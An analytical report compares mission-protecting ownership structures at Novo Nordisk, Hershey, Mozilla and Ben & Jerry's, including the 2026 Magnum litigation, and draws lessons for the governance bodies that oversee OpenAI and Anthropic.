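The Novo Nordisk Foundation is a Danish charity that funds medical research and controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Under its statutes, its aims are to provide a stable basis for the business and research of its companies and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. It holds its shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, according to BioSpace.

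Asianet Newsable reports that Novo Holdings has 77 per cent of the votes in Novo Nordisk. It owns only about 28 per cent of the capital, but this includes all the A shares, and each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. The A shares make up about 24 per cent of the capital, and Novo Holdings' B shares make up another 4 per cent.

The foundation used those votes in 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen steeply and the company had lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly. Helge Lund, the company's chair, wanted to add a few directors with new skills and keep the rest, but the foundation wanted a much larger change. In a statement quoted in Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave*, Lund said the board had considered the foundation's majority and decided to call a special meeting of shareholders.

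The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its candidates on 21 October. At the meeting 24 days later, on 14 November, seven directors stepped down, including Lund and his deputy, and Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair, according to Novo Nordisk (2025). Nobody went to court, and the foundation did not have to prove that the directors had broken a promise.

This is good evidence that a right to dismiss directors works, but the dispute was about commercial performance. The foundation was not asking the company to give up profit for the public's sake. Since one of its own aims is to keep the business strong, it seldom has to choose between profit and the public interest.

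Sørensen had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and chaired the foundation when he was elected. Like Bret Taylor at OpenAI, he led both the charity and the company it supervises. BioSpace reported that he told investors the foundation did not want to be so closely involved in the long term. He said he would stay for three years at most. He also handed the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, though Green sits on the foundation's board too. According to Novo Nordisk, when one of the foundation's candidates withdrew, the foundation left the new board to find two more directors for the following March. This restored a little of the board's ability to disagree with its owner.

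### Hershey's trust tries to sell

Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, put his controlling stake into a charitable trust for a school he had set up for orphans. By 2002 the trust held about 31 per cent of the company's shares and 77 per cent of the votes. More than half of the trust's wealth was in the stock, so the trustees decided to look for a buyer. A sale would have let the trust diversify its investments and probably brought a high price.

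Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the sale, although his office had earlier encouraged the trustees to diversify. The judge granted a temporary order on 4 September 2002. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10–7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Most of the trustees soon left under an agreement with the attorney general, and Pennsylvania passed a law that made it harder for such a trust to sell control of a company.

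Fisher's intervention stopped the sale, but it is debatable whether it protected the mission. The trust existed to educate poor children, and its founding deed did not require the trustees to keep the chocolate company. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) estimates from share prices that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including more than $850 million lost by the trust. An independent Hershey may have been better for the town, which a court could reasonably consider, but the school bore part of the loss.

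An attorney general who can enforce a company's mission may use that power to protect a different public interest instead. California's attorney general supervises OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and also has reason to care about jobs in the state. If the foundation wanted the company to slow down even though those jobs would be lost, he might not support it.

### Mozilla depends on Google

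The Mozilla Foundation, a California nonprofit whose mission is to keep the internet open and accessible to everyone, owns all of Mozilla Corporation, which develops the Firefox web browser. The foundation can therefore appoint and remove the company's directors, and there are no investors to demand dividends. The foundation is not publicly known to have dismissed the company's board for neglecting the mission.

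Mozilla's foundation has more complete control than Novo's, but its income is much less secure. Google pays Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90 per cent of the company's revenue and that Google supplied about 85 per cent of that. Roughly three-quarters of Mozilla's revenue came from Google, whose Chrome browser is Firefox's largest competitor.

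Muhlheim was testifying in an antitrust case in which a judge had already found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments of this kind. The US government wanted to ban the payments. Mozilla campaigns for competition on the internet, yet it opposed the ban because losing the money could have put Firefox out of business. In September 2025, the judge let Google keep paying but prohibited exclusive deals.

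Mozilla could honestly appeal to its mission, since users would have less choice if Firefox disappeared. But the foundation would have found it very hard to reach any other conclusion. An owner that holds every vote can still depend on a customer for its survival, much as Anthropic depends on its suppliers for computing power.

### Ben & Jerry's sells itself with conditions

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used the brand to campaign on causes from military spending to gay rights. The consumer goods company Unilever bought the business in 2000 for $326 million. According to a brief that Ben & Jerry's independent directors later filed in court, Unilever designed an unusual governance structure to make its bid stand out.

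Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, gave a court the merger agreement that set up this structure. The agreement created an 11-person board with seven independent (Class I) directors, who picked the candidates for their own seats each year. Conopco, the Unilever subsidiary that owned all the shares, had to elect those candidates. The other seats went to the chief executive, one Unilever appointee and two people named by Meadowbrook Lane, an investment firm.

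The agreement divided the decisions as follows.

| Subject | Board of Ben & Jerry's | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | "Primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing it | Must not prevent the company from meeting its obligations |
| Brand | Can block new products, changes in product standards, marketing content and uses of the trademark that it reasonably finds inconsistent with the brand's integrity | No equivalent power |
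| Finance and operations | Consulted on the yearly business plan | "Primary responsibility", and the last word on the plan |
| Chief executive | A committee takes part in discussions | Appoints and removes, after consulting in good faith |
| Charity | Divides the money among recipients | Can object if the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work stops being reasonably acceptable |

The company also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, an amount that grew with producer prices and sales volume. If both doubled, the payment would rise to $4.4 million. The foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years.

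The structure seems to have worked reasonably well for about two decades. The directors say they prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ingredients out of the ice cream. Unilever had a reason to tolerate this, because the brand's reputation was much of what it had bought. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," said Ronald Soiefer, its chief counsel at the time, stressing that the board was permanent.

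### From the West Bank to Magnum

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever publicly declared that it had always recognised the board's right to make decisions about the social mission, according to the directors' filing in *Ben & Jerry's Homemade, Inc. v. Unilever PLC* (2025). But in June 2022 Unilever sold the brand's rights in Israel and the occupied territory to a distributor who would keep selling the ice cream there.

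The board voted 5–2 to sue, and the two members Unilever had appointed voted against, according to Fortune (2022). In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's responsibility for the mission. It also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $20 million over ten years to a group supporting Palestinian farmers.

The peace lasted about a year. In the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the directors and the foundation alleged that Unilever then blocked four statements about Gaza, including a call for a ceasefire in December 2023, and barred a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 because it mentioned him. They also alleged that a Unilever executive told Dave Stever, the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's, to "limit the board access to management".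 The directors sued again in November 2024, and in March 2025 Unilever told them it intended to replace Stever. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept 19.9 per cent of it, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. Within days it introduced a nine-year limit on directors' service, which included years already served, and required directors to sign a new code of conduct.

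Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that by 23 January 2026, six of the eight directors had gone and the remaining two were linked to the parent company. The term limit removed three of the six, including Mittal. A Magnum spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the other three "chose to make themselves ineligible" by refusing to sign the code.

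The charitable foundation also lost its funding. It had to leave its office in July 2026 and announced that it would suspend operations at the end of the year unless it won in court (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum said it was still "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Both can be true if Magnum would resume payments only after the foundation accepted its conditions, which included term limits for trustees and restrictions on their criticism of Magnum.

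### The words in dispute

Most of the lawsuit concerns a few phrases in the 2000 agreement.

| Words in the agreement | The directors' and the foundation's reading | Unilever's and Magnum's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unilever "shall not otherwise remove" a director unless most directors in the same class ask for it | Making directors ineligible is the same as removing them. | The company validly changed its bylaws, and some directors chose not to qualify. |
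| The board has "primary responsibility" for the social mission | It decides what the company says on social questions. | The parent keeps ultimate authority, and the mission must stay nonpartisan. |
| "Good faith consultation" about the chief executive | Unilever made up its mind first, then gave the board four days to respond. | The chief executive left voluntarily. |
| Charitable payments continue unless the foundation stops being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever" | An audit found no wrongdoing, so the payments are due. | The audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial controls. |

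The defendants' arguments about authority and politics come from *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (BakeryAndSnacks, 2026). The critical account of the audit comes from *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down* (Alfred, 2026).

The directors have the better argument about removal. A promise not to remove directors would protect them very little if the owner could disqualify them the next day by writing a new rule. But the agreement also required every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, so Magnum had some basis for asking them to sign a code of conduct. The directors object that the new code would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media, which is much more than a promise to behave ethically.

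The phrase "primary responsibility" was a problem from the beginning because the agreement gave it to both the board, for the social mission, and Unilever, for finance and operations. A decision to stop selling ice cream somewhere involves both areas, and the agreement had no clear rule for settling the conflict.

### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, mainly because of who had brought them, leaving most of these questions unresolved, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the agreement did not let the Class I directors or the foundation sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He wrote that the directors' powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims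 against Unilever*, 2026), and they did not include suing for the company.

The sellers had considered this problem in 2000. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The report did not name them, but Meadowbrook Lane also filled two seats. If its directors were the ones who could sue, the sellers made one group of directors mainly responsible for protecting the mission and gave another group the power to enforce it.

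Under Castel's ruling, the directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments due under the 2022 settlement. Castel also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. If the directors win on eligibility, they might get their seats back, but they still could not sue on the company's behalf if its owner blocked another statement.

Soon after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signalled that it would replace the foundation (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the governance that the merger agreement required. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, and he regards the changes as an attempt to undermine the social mission's independence.

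On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). It accused her of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board, and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called this a campaign of intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights. These are one side's allegations, but they point to a real weakness in boards that choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees also do, because few people can correct such boards.

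Lawyers quoted in the Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) asked whether the structure was ever designed to last. It lasted twenty-one years, a respectable time for a contract of this kind, while Unilever was willing to accept the board's decisions. The board lost much of its power soon after that changed. Ben & Jerry's was Magnum's fastest-growing main brand in the second quarter of 2026, with sales up 9.2 per cent, so commercial failure does not explain the change.

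### Research on foundation-owned companies

Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg are among the many Danish companies that belong to foundations. Economists have long found the success of these companies puzzling, because no private owner gets rich by making sure they are well run.

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he compared companies among Denmark's 300 largest between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did about as well as the others. Thomsen and Rose (2004) reached a similar result for companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of the model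 often quote this research's finding that about 60 per cent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent of other companies.

The survival figure probably overstates the effect of foundation ownership. Founders usually hand over a company that is already successful, and a business that has lasted 20 years is more likely to last another 20, whoever owns it. Researchers can compare similar companies, but they cannot assign owners at random. Denmark also has a public authority that supervises these foundations, so the results may not hold in countries with weaker supervision.

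Survival and profit are also poor measures of whether a company serves its mission, since a company can last a century while neglecting the public purpose in its statutes. The research answers the common objection that a company will decay without profit-seeking owners, but it cannot show whether a foundation would stop a profitable product that was dangerous.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies performed better when the foundation's governance was more separate from the company's management. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a more distant foundation behaves more like an owner and judges the managers' results, while a closely involved one tends to defend its own decisions. Poor performance may partly explain the close involvement, since a foundation may step in when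 a company is in trouble, as Novo's did. Still, the finding weakens OpenAI's case for its overlapping boards.

### Five features that mattered

Five features explain much of the difference between these cases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) each have some of them.

| Feature | What happened elsewhere | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
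| Right to dismiss | Novo's foundation changed the board in 24 days. | None of its own. The Foundation's board can dismiss the company's directors. | It can freely replace three of seven directors, and a fourth under conditions. |
| Independent money | Mozilla relied on Google, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation on the company it criticised. | The Foundation is rich, but mostly in OpenAI shares. | Trustees have no stake in profits, but the trust looks to Anthropic for resources. |
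| Defined subject | Both sides at Ben & Jerry's had "primary responsibility". | Safety and security, without a published definition | A broad duty to see that profit and public benefit are balanced |
| Access to information | Unilever allegedly wanted to keep the board away from managers. | Its chair sees the company board's papers. Managers supply most of the rest. | It can request information, though Anthropic may sometimes refuse. |
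| Someone able to sue | An attorney general stopped Hershey's sale. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could not sue for the company. | Probably the Foundation. California's attorney general can also act. | The company and some stockholders can enforce the trustees' duties. |

A right to dismiss seems to be the most useful of the five, because its holder does not have to win a dispute over wording. The LTBT is stronger than the SSC in this respect. The trust's power also comes from a share of stock, whereas the directors of Ben & Jerry's had a contract with the company's sole shareholder. Anthropic's managers cannot simply impose a term limit on the trust's directors if it conflicts with the company's charter. The fourth seat is more vulnerable, since employees may have the final say on it.

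The SSC's remit is more clearly defined than that of the Ben & Jerry's board. A release affects both safety and revenue, just as the West Bank decision affected both the mission and sales, but OpenAI's agreement with California establishes which takes priority. Unilever never gave the Ben & Jerry's board such a clear rule for decisions that affected both the mission and sales.

Castel's ruling is a warning for both companies about the right to sue. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so the board would probably have to bring any case on its behalf. Most of the board's members are also directors of the company they would be suing. The unpublished contract behind the committee's approval right may specify who can enforce that right.

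The LTBT could presumably go to court if Anthropic refused to recognise a director it had elected. It would have more trouble suing directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, because its single share is probably too small a stake to bring such a case under Delaware law. It might have to replace the directors instead, or find a stockholder willing to sue.
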